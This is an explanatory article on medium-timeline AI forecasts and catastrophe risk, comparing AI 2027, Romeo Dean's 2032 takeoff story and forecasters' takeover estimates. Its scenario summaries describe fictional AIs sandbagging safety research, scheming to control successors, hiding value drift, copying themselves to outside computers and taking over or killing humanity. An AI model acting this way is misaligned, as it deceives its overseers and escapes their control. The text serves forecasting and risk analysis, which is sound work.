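# Medium-timeline scenarios of AI progress and what they imply for catastrophe risk

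## What a timeline scenario is and what "medium" means

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability. A timeline scenario is a concrete story of how the world might get there and what might follow. Some forecasters expect AI to outdo the best human experts at nearly everything by about 2028, while others expect slow progress over many decades. In medium-timeline scenarios, which fall between these two better-known positions, AI outdoes the experts in the 2030s, or it changes work and politics a great deal without ever far surpassing people.

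Timeline scenarios affect estimates of catastrophe risk because the date advanced AI arrives determines how long people have to prepare. A later date gives researchers more time to learn how to make AI systems reliably do what their developers intend, and governments more time to write and enforce rules. It also lengthens the period when AI can help someone design a pathogen but more advanced AI can't yet supply the defences.

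### Forecasts, medians, modes and scenarios

A careful forecast of when a milestone will happen is a probability distribution that covers the possible years and "never". Forecasters commonly summarize it with the median or the mode. The median is the date by which the forecaster gives the milestone a 50% chance of having happened, and the mode is the most likely year.

In a symmetrical distribution, the most likely year and the median are the same. AI forecasts are lopsided because there is a limit to how soon a milestone can arrive, but it might arrive very late. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) was accompanied by a personal forecast from Eli Lifland, who helped build the model. He gave a 10% chance that AI would fully automate coding by mid-2027, a 50% chance by mid-2032, and a 90% chance by 2085. The last two dates are more than fifty years apart, compared with five years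 for the first two. With such a long tail, the most likely year usually falls well before the median.

A scenario describes one of many possible courses of events. The best-known example, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025), tells a month-by-month story in which AI takes over AI research and passes the human level in 2027. Many readers took the title for the authors' central estimate. A note added in November 2025 explains that 2027 had been their modal year and that their medians were somewhat later. Lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median was 2027 when the team began drafting in early 2024, but had slipped to 2028 by publication in April 2025. Lifland's was 2031. The team kept the original date partly because a rewrite "would be annoying", according to *Introducing AI 2027*, a post on co-author Scott Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten. Alexander suggested reading the story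 as an "80th percentile fast scenario".

The confusion resurfaced in the press around the turn of 2026, after the AI Futures Project released its new model with later dates. The Guardian and other newspapers reported that a leading expert had delayed the timeline for AI's possible destruction of humanity. In January 2026 the group responded with *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. Journalists had compared the old mode with the new model's output and credited Kokotajlo with a figure that came from Lifland's settings. Both forecasts did lengthen when medians are compared. Kokotajlo's moved about two and a half years, from 2028 to December 2030, and Lifland's about three and a half, from 2031 to the start of 2035. The group also conceded that the mistake was easy to make because it had not displayed its old medians prominently.

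Apart from the date, a scenario's details make it less likely to come true. In AXRP's *50* (2026), an episode of a podcast on AI risk research, Lifland said that a vague story is more likely to come true, but a specific one gives other people something to dispute. The team tried to pick the most likely option for the major questions, which were the timing, whether the AI's goals would diverge from its developers' goals, and how involved the government would get. The smaller details were unlikely to prove right, and Lifland recalled giving perhaps a 10% or 20% chance to the particular goals that the story assigns to its AI systems.

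Always choosing the likeliest next event can also leave a scenario with too few surprises. Lifland gave the example of a startling event with a 3% chance of occurring each month. A writer who picks the likeliest outcome for each month will never include it, although the chance of at least one such event in five years is 84%. Lifland thought *AI 2027* probably had too few surprises.

The same habit can distort dates. A commenter in the online discussion *It looks like AI 2027 was posted on April 3rd, 2025?* objected that adding up the most likely next steps gives too early a date when each step could be delayed for a long time. Suppose that four steps must happen in turn, and that each will most likely take six months but takes a year on average. The most likely durations add up to two years. But if the durations are independent and follow a gamma distribution (a standard lopsided curve for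 waiting times), the most likely total is three and a half years. So if the team reached 2027 by adding up steps in this way, it was too early even as the most likely year.

Planners also use scenarios to prepare for what might happen, and probability matters less for that purpose. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, advises officials to use forecasts to structure scenarios rather than as point estimates. It draws a comparison with a crisis over Taiwan, which deserves a full contingency plan even if it is unlikely. Planners often write several scenarios at once. The European think tank CFG, for example, identified 25 parameters that could shape the course of AI and used them to build a set of contrasting futures instead of one most-likely storyline.

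### The milestones

Older forecasts were mostly about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a term with no agreed threshold, or transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The AI Futures Project largely replaced these terms with an ordered series of five milestones.

The first is the Automated Coder (AC). Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) define it in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* as AI good enough at coding that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Texts from 2025 use a much higher bar, the superhuman coder, which had to match a company whose programmers were all as good as its best one, worked 30 times faster, and each had 30 copies. Forecast dates for the two are therefore not quite interchangeable.

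Next is the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), an AI that a company would prefer, on its own, to a team of the world's best human AI researchers working without AI. Besides coding skill, a SAR needs research taste, the judgement to choose promising directions, select experiments and learn from the results. Taste matters because faster coding stops helping once a company has more experiments ready than computers to run them on. The group places a Superintelligent AI Researcher above the SAR. It exceeds the company's best human researcher by twice as much as that person exceeds the median researcher.

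The two upper milestones concern general ability. Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) is better than top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Under the AI Futures Project's test, a TED-AI placed in the present day with the resources of a large technology company and three months to prepare could automate 95% of the jobs that Americans do remotely. Superintelligence (ASI) is much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks, which the group defines as exceeding the best human by twice as much as the best human exceeds the median professional. The group calls its conversion from research skill to general skill very rough, so its dates for TED-AI and ASI are less well supported than its dates for AC.

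### Arrival, takeoff and diffusion

"How long until AI?" can mean several things. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) lists end points that people confuse: an AI with particular abilities, an effect on the physical world, AI research that proceeds without humans, a point of no return after which human decisions no longer change the outcome, a visible takeover, and everyone's death. The magazine Inc. confused the first with the last when it claimed in a headline that Kokotajlo had predicted the end of humanity in 2027. In Kokotajlo's scenario, the killing happens in 2030, and only in one of two endings.

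Three quantities need separate estimates. The arrival date is the year in which AI reaches a stated milestone. The takeoff is the period from AI that can automate AI research to superintelligence. It is fast if it lasts months and slow if it lasts many years. Diffusion is the spread of an existing technology through firms, public services and daily life.

A fast takeoff can follow even if AC arrives late. In December 2025 Lifland's median for AC was mid-2032, and he gave a 30% chance that the step from AC to ASI would take less than a year. On that view, AC could quite possibly arrive in the summer of 2032 and ASI before the summer of 2033. Kokotajlo argued that something like this could happen because companies will have accumulated vast computing power by the 2030s, and the first methods to reach AC will probably use it inefficiently. Better methods could then bring large gains quickly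 on existing hardware.

The opposite pattern may still be more common. In the group's model, early arrival goes with fast takeoff because some of the same assumptions drive both. In 17% of all simulations, research taste alone made each doubling of AI's research speed-up come much sooner than the last, with the gaps shrinking at least as steeply as in the group's earlier model. The share was 35% among simulations where the superhuman coder arrived in 2027. Kokotajlo was not sure that the correlation was right. So the arrival date is evidence about the speed of the takeoff but does not determine it.

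The pace of diffusion is harder to estimate. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between technical capability, deployment and the transformation of society, and cite a 2023 survey of AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues. The median respondent expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2047, but full automation of labour only by 2116. Sarma and colleagues read the second figure as including economic deployment, which would mean that diffusion takes generations. But according to the AI Futures Project, that question was about when all occupations become *automatable*, which is still a matter of capability. Some of the 69-year gap may come from how the questions were worded, so the gap is poor evidence for how long adoption takes.

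### The catastrophes at issue

Catastrophe means the death of a large share of humanity, or a lasting loss of human control over the future. The main routes to it are these:

- AI takeover: AI systems gain decisive control over the world against human wishes.
- Gradual disempowerment: humans lose influence step by step as AI replaces them in the economy, the state and culture, with no single seizure of power.
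- Great power war: major states fight each other, for instance because one fears that another's lead in AI will become permanent.
- Misuse: people use AI to kill on a mass scale, for example with an engineered pandemic.
- Extreme concentration of power: a handful of people use AI to control most of the world's resources.
- Value lock-in: a society hands decisions to AI built around hastily chosen values, or uses technology to stop later generations from reconsidering them.

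### Three senses of "medium"

"Medium" most often refers to a date. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a research note on how to divide effort between possible futures, compares three cases for fully automated AI research and development, a milestone close to SAR. It arrives by the end of 2027 in the short case, 2035 in the medium case, and 2045 in the long case.

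"Medium" can also describe a limit on how capable AI becomes. In *A Medium Scenario*, Lenthall-Cleary, Gaboriault and Lopez (2025) call a future "low" if new AI has little effect, "medium" if AI has large effects but stops short of superintelligence, and "high" if superintelligence brings utopia, dystopia or extinction. They note that these terms are not standard and that they meant to illustrate a plausible future, not predict the exact one. A medium limit on capability does not imply a medium date, since AI agents in their story can do most office jobs by the spring of 2027.

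The remaining sense is a rate: AI keeps improving at about its present pace, neither stalling nor speeding up sharply.

| Sense | Medium | Alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| Date, in the cases of Forethought | Fully automated AI research by the end of 2035 | By the end of 2027 (short) or 2045 (long) |
| Ceiling, in the terms of Lenthall-Cleary and colleagues | Large effects without superintelligence | Little effect (low), or superintelligence that remakes or ends the human world (high) |
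| Rate | Progress at about its present pace | A stall, or sharp acceleration |

A medium rate of AI progress implied a medium timeline in 2025, but by late 2026 it no longer did. In December 2025 Kokotajlo extrapolated exponential growth in AI's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in skilled-human working time, that an AI completes at a stated success rate. On that trend, AC would arrive in 2034, or in 2030 if the horizon kept doubling about every four months, as it recently had. Eleven months later, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) projected that if the recent pace of progress continued without further acceleration, SAR, a harder milestone than AC, would arrive by about the end of 2027.

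Date bands also become outdated simply because time passes. When Forethought published its three cases in January 2026, the short one had almost two years to run and the medium one almost ten. By December 2026, the short case had thirteen months left. The medium case also depends on its starting date, because Forethought assumes that AI at the level of early 2026 will have had a decade to spread through society before AI research is fully automated. Kokotajlo's median for AGI moved only from 2029 in August 2021 to about 2030 in November 2025, but the remaining time shrank from eight years to five.

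Forecasters also change their minds, and in 2026 several did so quickly. The *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median for AC moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months. Lifland began the year with a median of 2035 for TED-AI, well within the medium range. The *Q3.5 Timelines Update* reports that by November Lifland and all his co-authors thought SAR would likely arrive in 2027 and gave a 35–65% chance of TED-AI before 2028. Mowshowitz agreed with the direction of the change but put the chance of SAR in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. The Q3.5 forecast assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown. A government or an agreement between companies could still push arrival into the 2030s by deliberately limiting the speed of frontier AI development, which is called pacing.

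## The case for superhuman AI by about 2028

The case for very early arrival rests on a feedback loop. AI companies automate coding, which speeds up AI research, and the better AI that results takes over the rest of the research. People who expect this loop to start soon and run quickly think AI could pass the best human experts by about 2028. *AI 2027* describes in detail how that might happen. The story was written by repeatedly asking what would happen next, and it was scrapped and restarted many times.

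### From coding agents to a vote

The story follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose rivals are three to nine months behind. In 2025 AI agents are still unreliable, and OpenBrain concentrates on models that help with AI research. By early 2026 its Agent-1 model lets the company make progress on algorithms 50% faster than it could without AI. About half of AI progress comes from better algorithms, and the rest comes from more computing power, or compute.

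In January 2027 Agent-2 triples the pace of algorithmic progress. OpenBrain doesn't release it, partly because tests suggest that if it escaped, it might be able to hack into servers, copy itself and avoid detection. In February Chinese spies steal Agent-2's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The theft helps China's leading company, DeepCent, narrow OpenBrain's lead.

The next model, Agent-3, is a superhuman coder. By March OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of it, which do the work of 50,000 of the best human coders at 30 times human speed. But algorithmic progress is only four times as fast as it would be without AI, because research taste and compute for experiments are limited. OpenBrain therefore trains Agent-3 in research taste and large-scale teamwork. By June most of the company's human researchers can no longer contribute anything useful.

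Agent-4, a superhuman AI researcher (SAR), follows in September. Its 300,000 copies think about 50 times as fast as people and make a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week. Agent-4 is misaligned, meaning its goals differ from those its developers intended. Its training mostly rewarded success at difficult tasks. It also rewarded claims that merely looked honest, except in a few areas where researchers could check the answers. Agent-4 ends up valuing success at tasks and progress in AI research, and treats the company's rules as a nuisance. It plans to make its successor, Agent-5, serve Agent-4's goals rather than the company's, and does not try to escape.

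The safety team finds that Agent-4 does better at some safety research when they add random noise to it, as if it had been holding back. Tools that examine its internal activity also find signs that it is thinking about deception and takeover during unrelated work. But the evidence is circumstantial, and DeepCent is only two months behind. In October a whistleblower leaks the team's memo, and the government and the company form a joint committee to decide what to do with Agent-4.

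### The two endings

In the first ending, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. OpenBrain makes some quick fixes, the warning signs disappear, and Agent-4 designs Agent-5 with the single goal of making the world safe for Agent-4. Agent-5 is so useful that senior officials come to depend on its advice, and by the end of 2027 people have probably lost their last chance of keeping control.

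In 2028 the American and Chinese AIs each persuade their own country that the other is building terrible weapons. Both countries respond by letting AI run special zones full of robot factories. In 2029 the two AIs propose a peace treaty, under which a jointly designed successor replaces them both. The successor serves the goals of the two misaligned AIs, though people believe it serves humanity. In mid-2030 it kills almost everyone with biological weapons.

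In the second ending, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down. OpenBrain cuts off the shared memory that copies of Agent-4 use to coordinate and brings in several dozen outside experts. Isolated copies then contradict one another under questioning, which gives the company enough evidence to shut Agent-4 down. OpenBrain replaces it with a weaker model that reasons in readable English, so researchers can spot any plotting.

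OpenBrain loses its lead because of the change. To compensate, the President shuts down five rival American projects and moves most of their compute to OpenBrain. Researchers learn to train an aligned model by comparing the goals they intended with the reasoning they can read, and an aligned superintelligence exists by April 2028. China's AI is still misaligned and secretly betrays its own government in a deal with the American AI. Humanity survives and prospers, but ten to twenty executives and officials control the AI.

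### Which steps the authors argue for

The scenario requires five things to be true: coding automation arrives soon, it greatly speeds up research, a shortage of compute does not stop the acceleration, misalignment goes unnoticed or unpunished, and governments let development continue. The arguments for the first three are quantitative, but those for the last two rely mainly on judgement.

They also trusted the early part of the story more than the later part. Up to the end of 2026, they mostly extended existing trends in compute, algorithms and test scores. After that, AI in the story changes the speed of its own development. They thought the events of 2027 could plausibly unfold up to five times faster or slower than in the story, taking anywhere from about ten weeks to five years.

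The argument for early coding automation began as an intuition. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, an interview published in August 2026 but recorded earlier, Lifland recalled that Kokotajlo had thought AI was already good at most things except long, multi-step tasks. Companies had done little training on such tasks, so much more of it might be enough. The team later extrapolated the time horizons published by METR, an organisation that measures AI abilities.

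The forecast depended heavily on how the team extrapolated the trend. Lifland gave a 45% weight to steady exponential growth and another 45% to growth in which each doubling comes sooner than the last. He favoured acceleration because an AI that beats people at tasks of every length has, in effect, an infinite time horizon, which steady doubling never reaches. He also thought moving from hundred-year tasks to five-hundred-year tasks takes fewer new skills than moving from one-minute tasks to five-minute tasks.

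In the accelerating version, each doubling took 10% less time than the one before. At that rate, infinitely many doublings would fit into ten times the length of the first. Lifland chose 10% because it seemed roughly reasonable. When AXRP's host, Daniel Filan, suggested that someone with different intuitions could fit the same data and get 2045, Lifland replied that this was unavoidable until forecasters agreed on which trend to extrapolate. So the argument shows that automated coding by 2027 was possible, but gives little reason to prefer that date to one several years later.

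The next assumption is that AI will greatly speed up research. The team estimated how long human researchers would need to get from one milestone to the next without AI help, then divided that time by the expected speed-up from AI. In Lifland's example, a step that takes people three years takes about seven months if AI makes research five times faster. The speed-ups came from rough calculations and surveys, and the human durations were cruder guesses.

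The team also made a mistake in modeling the years before coding automation. It assumed that AI able to double the speed of research would keep software progress at double speed, even though discoveries get harder as the easy ones run out. Correcting this was one reason the team's newer model gave later dates.

In the scenario, limited compute constrains research but does not stop the acceleration. The original calculation assumed no new chips after coding automation, so all progress had to come from using existing chips better. Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, doubts that software alone could achieve so much. In a discussion with Kokotajlo published by Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, he put the chance of such a software-driven explosion within three years at 10–20%, while Kokotajlo thought it more likely than not. Scott Alexander, a co-author of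 the scenario, allows that compute may matter more than he expected. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, one of his reasons for a later date is a worldwide compute bottleneck around 2028, which could also slow work on algorithms.

The team had no comparable calculation for misalignment. It listed the goals an AI might acquire in training and picked one that seemed plausible. Lifland told AXRP that the AI in the story is misaligned because this was the team's median view when it started, and that he was "generally confused" about the chance of alignment going well. The team does explain how misalignment could arise, since training can reward an AI for appearing honest, but this doesn't show how often it would occur or how often ordinary safety work would correct it.

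The scenario's portrayal of the government is also a judgement about what is most likely. Officials in it have reasons to continue, above all the fear that a pause would hand the lead to China. But the scenario leaves the decision itself open, so the same 6–4 vote can go either way.

### Why the story implies high risk

Speed is the main reason. Only eight months pass between the first superhuman coder and Agent-5. The safety team finds evidence against Agent-4 in September, and the committee has to act on it in October. People also fall behind in checking the models' work, because Agent-3 does in a day what takes them several days to verify. By the time misalignment becomes dangerous, the misaligned model is doing much of the safety research and running the company's cybersecurity.

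Very few people could intervene. In January 2027 only about 200 OpenBrain researchers and 50 government officials are supposed to know what Agent-2 can do, and only ten of the researchers work on alignment. The public first hears of Agent-4 through the leak. Even the British government's AI safety institute knows nothing, because its agreement with OpenBrain covers only released models.

A mistake can also be permanent, because once a misaligned AI trains its successors, each generation inherits the problem and the humans checking it are further behind. With more time, researchers could find failures in weaker models and test fixes before building stronger ones. Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, a reply to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown.

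Lifland and his co-authors ran into this problem when they wrote the hopeful ending. They tried to write a version that would still end well if alignment needed more than two or three months of delay, Lifland told AXRP, but they couldn't find realistic political circumstances that would allow it. In the published version, humanity depends on researchers solving alignment quickly, and Lifland said people "barely got by".

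Human extinction is less certain in the scenario than loss of control. Lifland put the chance that a misaligned AI in control would kill everyone at under 50%, because keeping people alive would take very little of its resources. Many of his co-authors put it close to 50% when they wrote the scenario. In the racing ending, however, people permanently lose control more than two years before the AI kills them, and that loss is already a catastrophe.

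### Warnings in November 2026

By November 2026, some researchers thought that real events were ahead of the scenario. Lifland and colleagues put the acceleration five months ahead, based on METR's estimate of how much AI was speeding up progress at Anthropic. They warned that companies were not on track to align a superhuman AI researcher (SAR).

Paul Christiano gave one of the starkest warnings. He heads the Alignment Research Center, previously led AI safety work at a US government institute, and had recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports that Christiano opened the Hinton Lectures in Toronto by saying there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. About a week later, he gave more specific figures on a podcast, where he spoke as a private citizen.

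In the interview *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), Christiano described a severe risk of takeover within the next 6 to 12 months. He put the risk over the next year at "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", and significantly higher than 10% if companies went ahead at full speed. He also saw perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slowed down. If a takeover in that time would require superintelligence, these figures imply that superintelligence built at full speed would have well over a 30% chance of taking over.

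According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, Christiano said it was urgent to find out whether AI that could overthrow the government was three, six or twelve months away. These shorter dates were possibilities he could not rule out, not predictions of a takeover. Mowshowitz also reports that Christiano gave a 50% chance of disaster at full speed, but that figure is from a paraphrase, not a direct quotation.

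In Christiano's takeover story, as Häggström (2026) summarizes it in *Timelines are getting crazy short*, a swarm of AI agents gains control of the company running it and then copies itself to outside computers. Billions of copies take over the internet's infrastructure, and the AIs then overthrow the US government. In *AI 2027*, by contrast, Agent-4 stays inside its company and gains power by being useful. A safety plan designed to stop only one of these routes might not stop the other.

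Weak security makes Christiano's scenario harder to stop. If a company discovered a danger and slowed down, a rival could steal its models or methods and continue. Constantin reports that Christiano wanted companies to stop improving their training algorithms until they had fixed their security, which he thought would take months, possibly a year. According to Patel, Christiano also thinks no single current alignment method has better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control.

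Others gave similar warnings with different degrees of confidence. Kokotajlo told Patel that people would probably lose control to misaligned AI within a couple of years unless companies slowed down substantially, though he did not think it likely that everyone would be dead by then. Jurkovic (2026), in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, suggests a median of early 2028 for superintelligence without a slowdown, and argues that avoiding catastrophe could require a pause or aggressive pacing within 6 to 12 months. Mowshowitz thought humanity could realistically pass the point of no return in 2027, though he considered this unlikely. He knew of no plan that would make superintelligence likely to go well if it arrived that soon.

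These estimates are not independent evidence. METR's findings influenced several of them, and most of the people who made them had worried about AI takeover for years. Most of the estimates are also conditional on companies continuing at full speed, so they would not be proved wrong if companies slowed down.

### Objections to the story and the authors' replies

The scenario attracted much more attention than Lifland expected, including from people who disagreed with it but found it worth reading. He told AXRP he was disappointed that other people wrote so few good alternative scenarios. But Peter Johnson and the blogger titotal found problems in the forecasting model that led the team to change it.

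A common objection is that the story needs too many things to happen in turn. If each of its five main assumptions had a 70% chance of being true and they were independent, the chance that all five are true would be only 17%. Lifland replies that the assumptions are not independent, since early coding automation makes a fast takeoff more likely.

He also said that many details could change without changing the outcome. The safety techniques in the story are only examples, and the biological weapon is one of many ways an AI with that much control could remove people. This is a good defence of the general danger, but it doesn't make the particular plot or its dates much more likely. It also doesn't support the claim that the AI would be misaligned, which the outcome depends on and which has the least evidence behind it.

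Another objection is that if people find it so hard to give an AI the goals they want, it's not obvious why Agent-4 succeeds in controlling its successor at the first attempt. Lifland told AXRP that Agent-4 could put at least a thousand times as much quality-adjusted effort into the problem as human researchers could. He also suggested, though he was unsure, that it might be easier to pass on goals an AI already has than to instil new ones. Filan noted that if Agent-4 simply wanted power for itself, it would not automatically build a successor that wanted power for Agent-4.

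The assumption of a single leading company has held up less well. Lifland conceded on the AXRP podcast that a close race between several companies had become more likely. When the team began writing in early 2024, OpenAI seemed to be ahead, and changing the number of companies later would have meant rewriting much of the story. He thought the team could have foreseen the closer race, because no single company was going to have most of the compute.

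A close race would lower the risk in some ways and raise it in others. Companies would probably release their best models sooner, so the public would have a better idea of what AI could do. Control of AI would be less concentrated, and one company's AI could help detect another's if it escaped. But companies that don't trust one another would find it harder to slow down, and the leader would have less time to work on safety before its rivals caught up.

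Lifland also doubted that the race would stay close. During a fast takeoff, a two-month lead could mean a large difference in ability, and the leader could use it to buy more chips or win the government's support. One company could then still become dominant, as in the story, but only after a more hurried race.

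## A scenario in which superhuman AI arrives in the 2030s

*A 2032 Takeoff Story* (2025) is one of the few detailed alternatives to *AI 2027*. Romeo Dean, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, spent three Sundays in late 2025 writing down the future he then thought most likely. In his scenario, AI companies don't fully automate coding until about the end of 2032. Superintelligence follows in 2033 in one ending and in 2035 in the other.

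Dean warned that he had done little research for the story and that its endings were the weakest part. He has since changed his mind about the date. In November 2026 he joined Lifland and colleagues in forecasting a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) for 2027. But the story still gives an unusually full account of how AI could become a large part of the economy years before it can do AI research by itself.

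Dean began by asking what AI companies seemed to care about most. In *AI 2027* the answer had been agents and coding, but by late 2025 he thought it was products and revenue. He then extrapolated several trends. His favourite was AI revenue, because it is a broad trend with several years of history and doesn't depend on the peculiarities of one test.

### A growing share of the economy

In the first half of 2026, the four largest American AI companies in Dean's story approach a combined revenue of $100 billion a year, four times as much as in mid-2025. They improve their products by rewarding AI for doing tasks well, which requires data on how people use it. A company with 100 times more users can collect 100 times more feedback, such as whether people correct the AI's work. The feedback improves the product, which brings in more users. Dean calls this a deployment race. Once a company has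 about 100 million users in some field, its rivals can hardly catch up.

By late 2028 the four companies earn $1 trillion a year, about 1% of world output. Part of the gain comes from a new design in which models pass their reasoning from one step to the next as internal signals, which researchers call neuralese, instead of writing it out as earlier models did. The new models make fewer mistakes and work more efficiently, but developers can no longer check their reasoning by reading it.

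AI's share of the work is much larger than its share of output because it is so cheap. The average business user pays $3,000 a year, or about $1.50 per working hour, for work that used to cost between $15 and $150 an hour. Dean estimates that by 2028 AI has automated more than 10% of the tasks in the 2024 economy.

| | 2025 | Late 2028 | Late 2032 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly AI revenue | About $25 billion | $1 trillion | $10 trillion |
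| Share of the 2024 economy's tasks done by AI | Not given | Over 10% | About 50% |
| US unemployment | 4% | 5% | 10% |
| US labour force participation | 62% | 60% | 55% |

The $10 trillion in 2032 is nearly 10% of 2024 world output but closer to 5% of 2032 output, because the world economy has grown by an average of 6% a year. A typical consumer AI company has three billion users and earns $400 a year from each through subscriptions, advertising, shopping commissions and devices. A typical business-focused company charges $4,000 a year for each of 500 million office workers.

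These numbers are rough. The large companies Dean describes would together earn about $5 trillion to $8.5 trillion, so smaller ones would have to earn the rest. His summary puts unemployment at 7–8%, not 10%. He also writes that only 45% of working-age Americans have a job in 2032, but the participation and unemployment rates in the table imply just under 50%.

Even so, people in this story see much more of AI's effects before the dangerous period than people in *AI 2027* do. By 2028, about 8% of Americans have at some point lost a job because of AI, while about 5% have found one in a new AI-driven industry. The media cover the people who lost jobs far more. By 2032, AI is the most important election issue, but the government limits worker replacement and AI companions without restricting frontier development. One of Dean's main open questions is whether unemployment would lead to a slowdown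 in AI development. If it did, later events in the story might not happen on his dates.

### China's chips and robots

China's main weakness is lithography, the use of light to print circuits on silicon. Dean estimates that in 2023 China was about 15 years behind ASML, the Dutch company that leads the field. In late 2026 the Chinese government triples its support for the chip industry to $120 billion a year. Chinese companies hire foreign engineers and take ASML's machines apart, and the state steals designs through cyberattacks. With this help, China advances twice as fast as ASML once did.

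In late 2027 China can mass-produce machines for making chips like those the United States had in 2020. By early 2031 it has the extreme ultraviolet machines needed to make the most advanced chips. Adjusted for quality, it then produces half as much computing power as the Western supply chain, up from a tenth six years earlier. At that rate it would overtake the West in about two and a half years.

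China also builds robots more cheaply than the United States. By 2032 each country has spent about $400 billion on them, which has bought China 200 million robots at $2,000 each and the United States 40 million at $10,000 each. About a tenth are in homes, and most of the others work in factories or on building sites. China later uses its robots to help build chip factories.

Dean had already changed his mind about parts of this scenario when he published it. After talking to experts, he treated its lithography dates as about his 30th percentile forecast instead of his median, so he thought China would probably take longer. Slower progress in lithography would particularly weaken the second ending, in which China overtakes the West in chip production by 2034. The story also relies on companies training robots in realistic AI-generated video worlds, but he came to think that other kinds of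 simulation, recordings of people doing physical tasks, or warehouses full of practising robots were more plausible.

Electricity is another of China's advantages in the story. A commenter replied that a $20,000 chip needs only about $4,100 worth of solar panels and batteries to run almost around the clock. Power would then hold the United States back only if the country stopped companies from building the supply, which another commenter thought it often did.

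### Why coding takes until 2032

By early 2030, AI in Dean's story can do many office tasks that take people several hours, but companies still haven't automated coding. On an extended version of METR's 2025 tests, the best AI has a time horizon of one working month at 80% reliability. On newer tests that better reflect real software work, its horizon is only eight hours and doubles every eight months. The older tests had too few tasks that involve complicated systems or where a programmer can't quickly check whether something works.

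AI at this stage is like an unlimited supply of junior interns. It speeds up AI research by 40%, but experienced programmers still have to check its code, and they can often write sensitive code faster themselves.

Dean gives two reasons for the delay. First, companies lack a cheap way to judge long, complex tasks. An automatic test can show within seconds whether a short program works, so a company can reward AI for millions of successful attempts. For a month-long project there may be no such test, and paying people to supply examples or grades at that scale costs too much. Second, AI doesn't get much better at tasks longer than the ones it was trained on. If it did, companies could train it on day-long tasks and then give it month-long ones. The delay requires both assumptions, since either cheap feedback or good generalization would prevent it.

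The difference between the two sets of tests has a large effect on the date. A working month is about 20 times as long as eight hours, and at eight months per doubling, AI would need almost three years to get from one to the other.

In late 2030 companies start organizing up to 100 AI agents into teams that share memory and divide up week-long jobs. The time horizon on realistic tasks reaches two weeks by the end of 2031 and four months by October 2032. It then begins to double every month, and in January 2033 AI passes Dean's threshold for a superhuman coder: year-long tasks at 90% reliability. (His summary rounds this to 2032.)

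A date around 2032 was not unusual when Dean was writing. A few months later, METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) reached a similar result with eight parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model. METR also noted that the larger model's date for automated coding could move from 2028 to 2049 depending on one parameter, which controls whether each doubling of the time horizon comes faster than the last. Dean's date is well inside that range, as are much earlier and much later dates.

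### The fast branch

The story splits after January 2033. Dean advises other scenario writers to split theirs at this point too, with one branch for a fairly fast takeoff and another for a fairly slow one.

In the fast branch, the leading American company has a coding model, SuperCoder-1, whose research taste matches that of the company's median researcher. The company gives it as much computing power as 100 million H100s (an Nvidia chip widely used in the early 2020s), five times what the company used for all its internal research the year before. One month later, an improved version has the research taste of the best human researchers, and by April its successor is better than any of them.

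Both of these later models are secretly misaligned. They pursue things that only correlated with reward during training, and the successor is also loyal to its predecessor. The company finds a lot of evidence of this, but it keeps running the models under restrictions and using their research. The models invent what Dean calls brain-like algorithms, which need about a thousandth as much data to learn the same things.

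The company's leaders are alarmed enough that they don't let a misaligned model directly train the new AI, Brain-Like-1. They spend about two months working out how to teach it to love humans. By July they fear that a rival has discovered or stolen the new algorithm, and they have convinced themselves that their method will work. Within days of the start of training, Brain-Like-1 is better than the top human experts at everything, and by the end of the summer it is far beyond them. The US government knows little about this.

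Brain-Like-1 loves humans at first, much as a child loves toys. It invents wonderful technology, and nobody needs to die any more. But love for humans is only a small part of what it values, and its values drift as its many copies accumulate billions of years' worth of experience. It spreads through the galaxy, turning planets and stars into machinery that simulates whatever satisfies it most. About a century later it does the same to the solar system, wiping out humanity.

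Kokotajlo, who commented on a draft, didn't find this convincing. He asked why the AI would get bored, and why its space probes would eventually destroy Earth. He suggested that AI which learns from very little data might also have unstable goals, as people do. The order in which someone reads a few philosophy books can permanently change what they value, and an AI civilization might go through a century's worth of such influences in less than a year. The AIs would notice the drift partway through and decide not to tell anyone. Dean thought this was a much better explanation. But it still relies on an analogy with people, and nobody has built a brain-like AI to test it on.

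### The slow branch

In the other branch, the breakthrough of early 2033 is continual learning, the ability of AI to learn on the job. Millions of copies can combine what they learn from their work without getting worse at other things. Patel argued in an essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025) that the lack of this ability was a major reason companies found it hard to get humanlike work out of AI.

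Dean expects this kind of AI to improve more slowly because it needs experience from real use. Coding is automated, but the models' research taste is still worse than most AI company researchers'. Chinese spies report the method, and within months several companies in both countries have it.

In late 2033 the two governments agree to keep humans involved in military AI decisions and to ban some uses of AI in biology and chemistry. Both secretly break the agreement, and each knows from its spies that the other is doing so.

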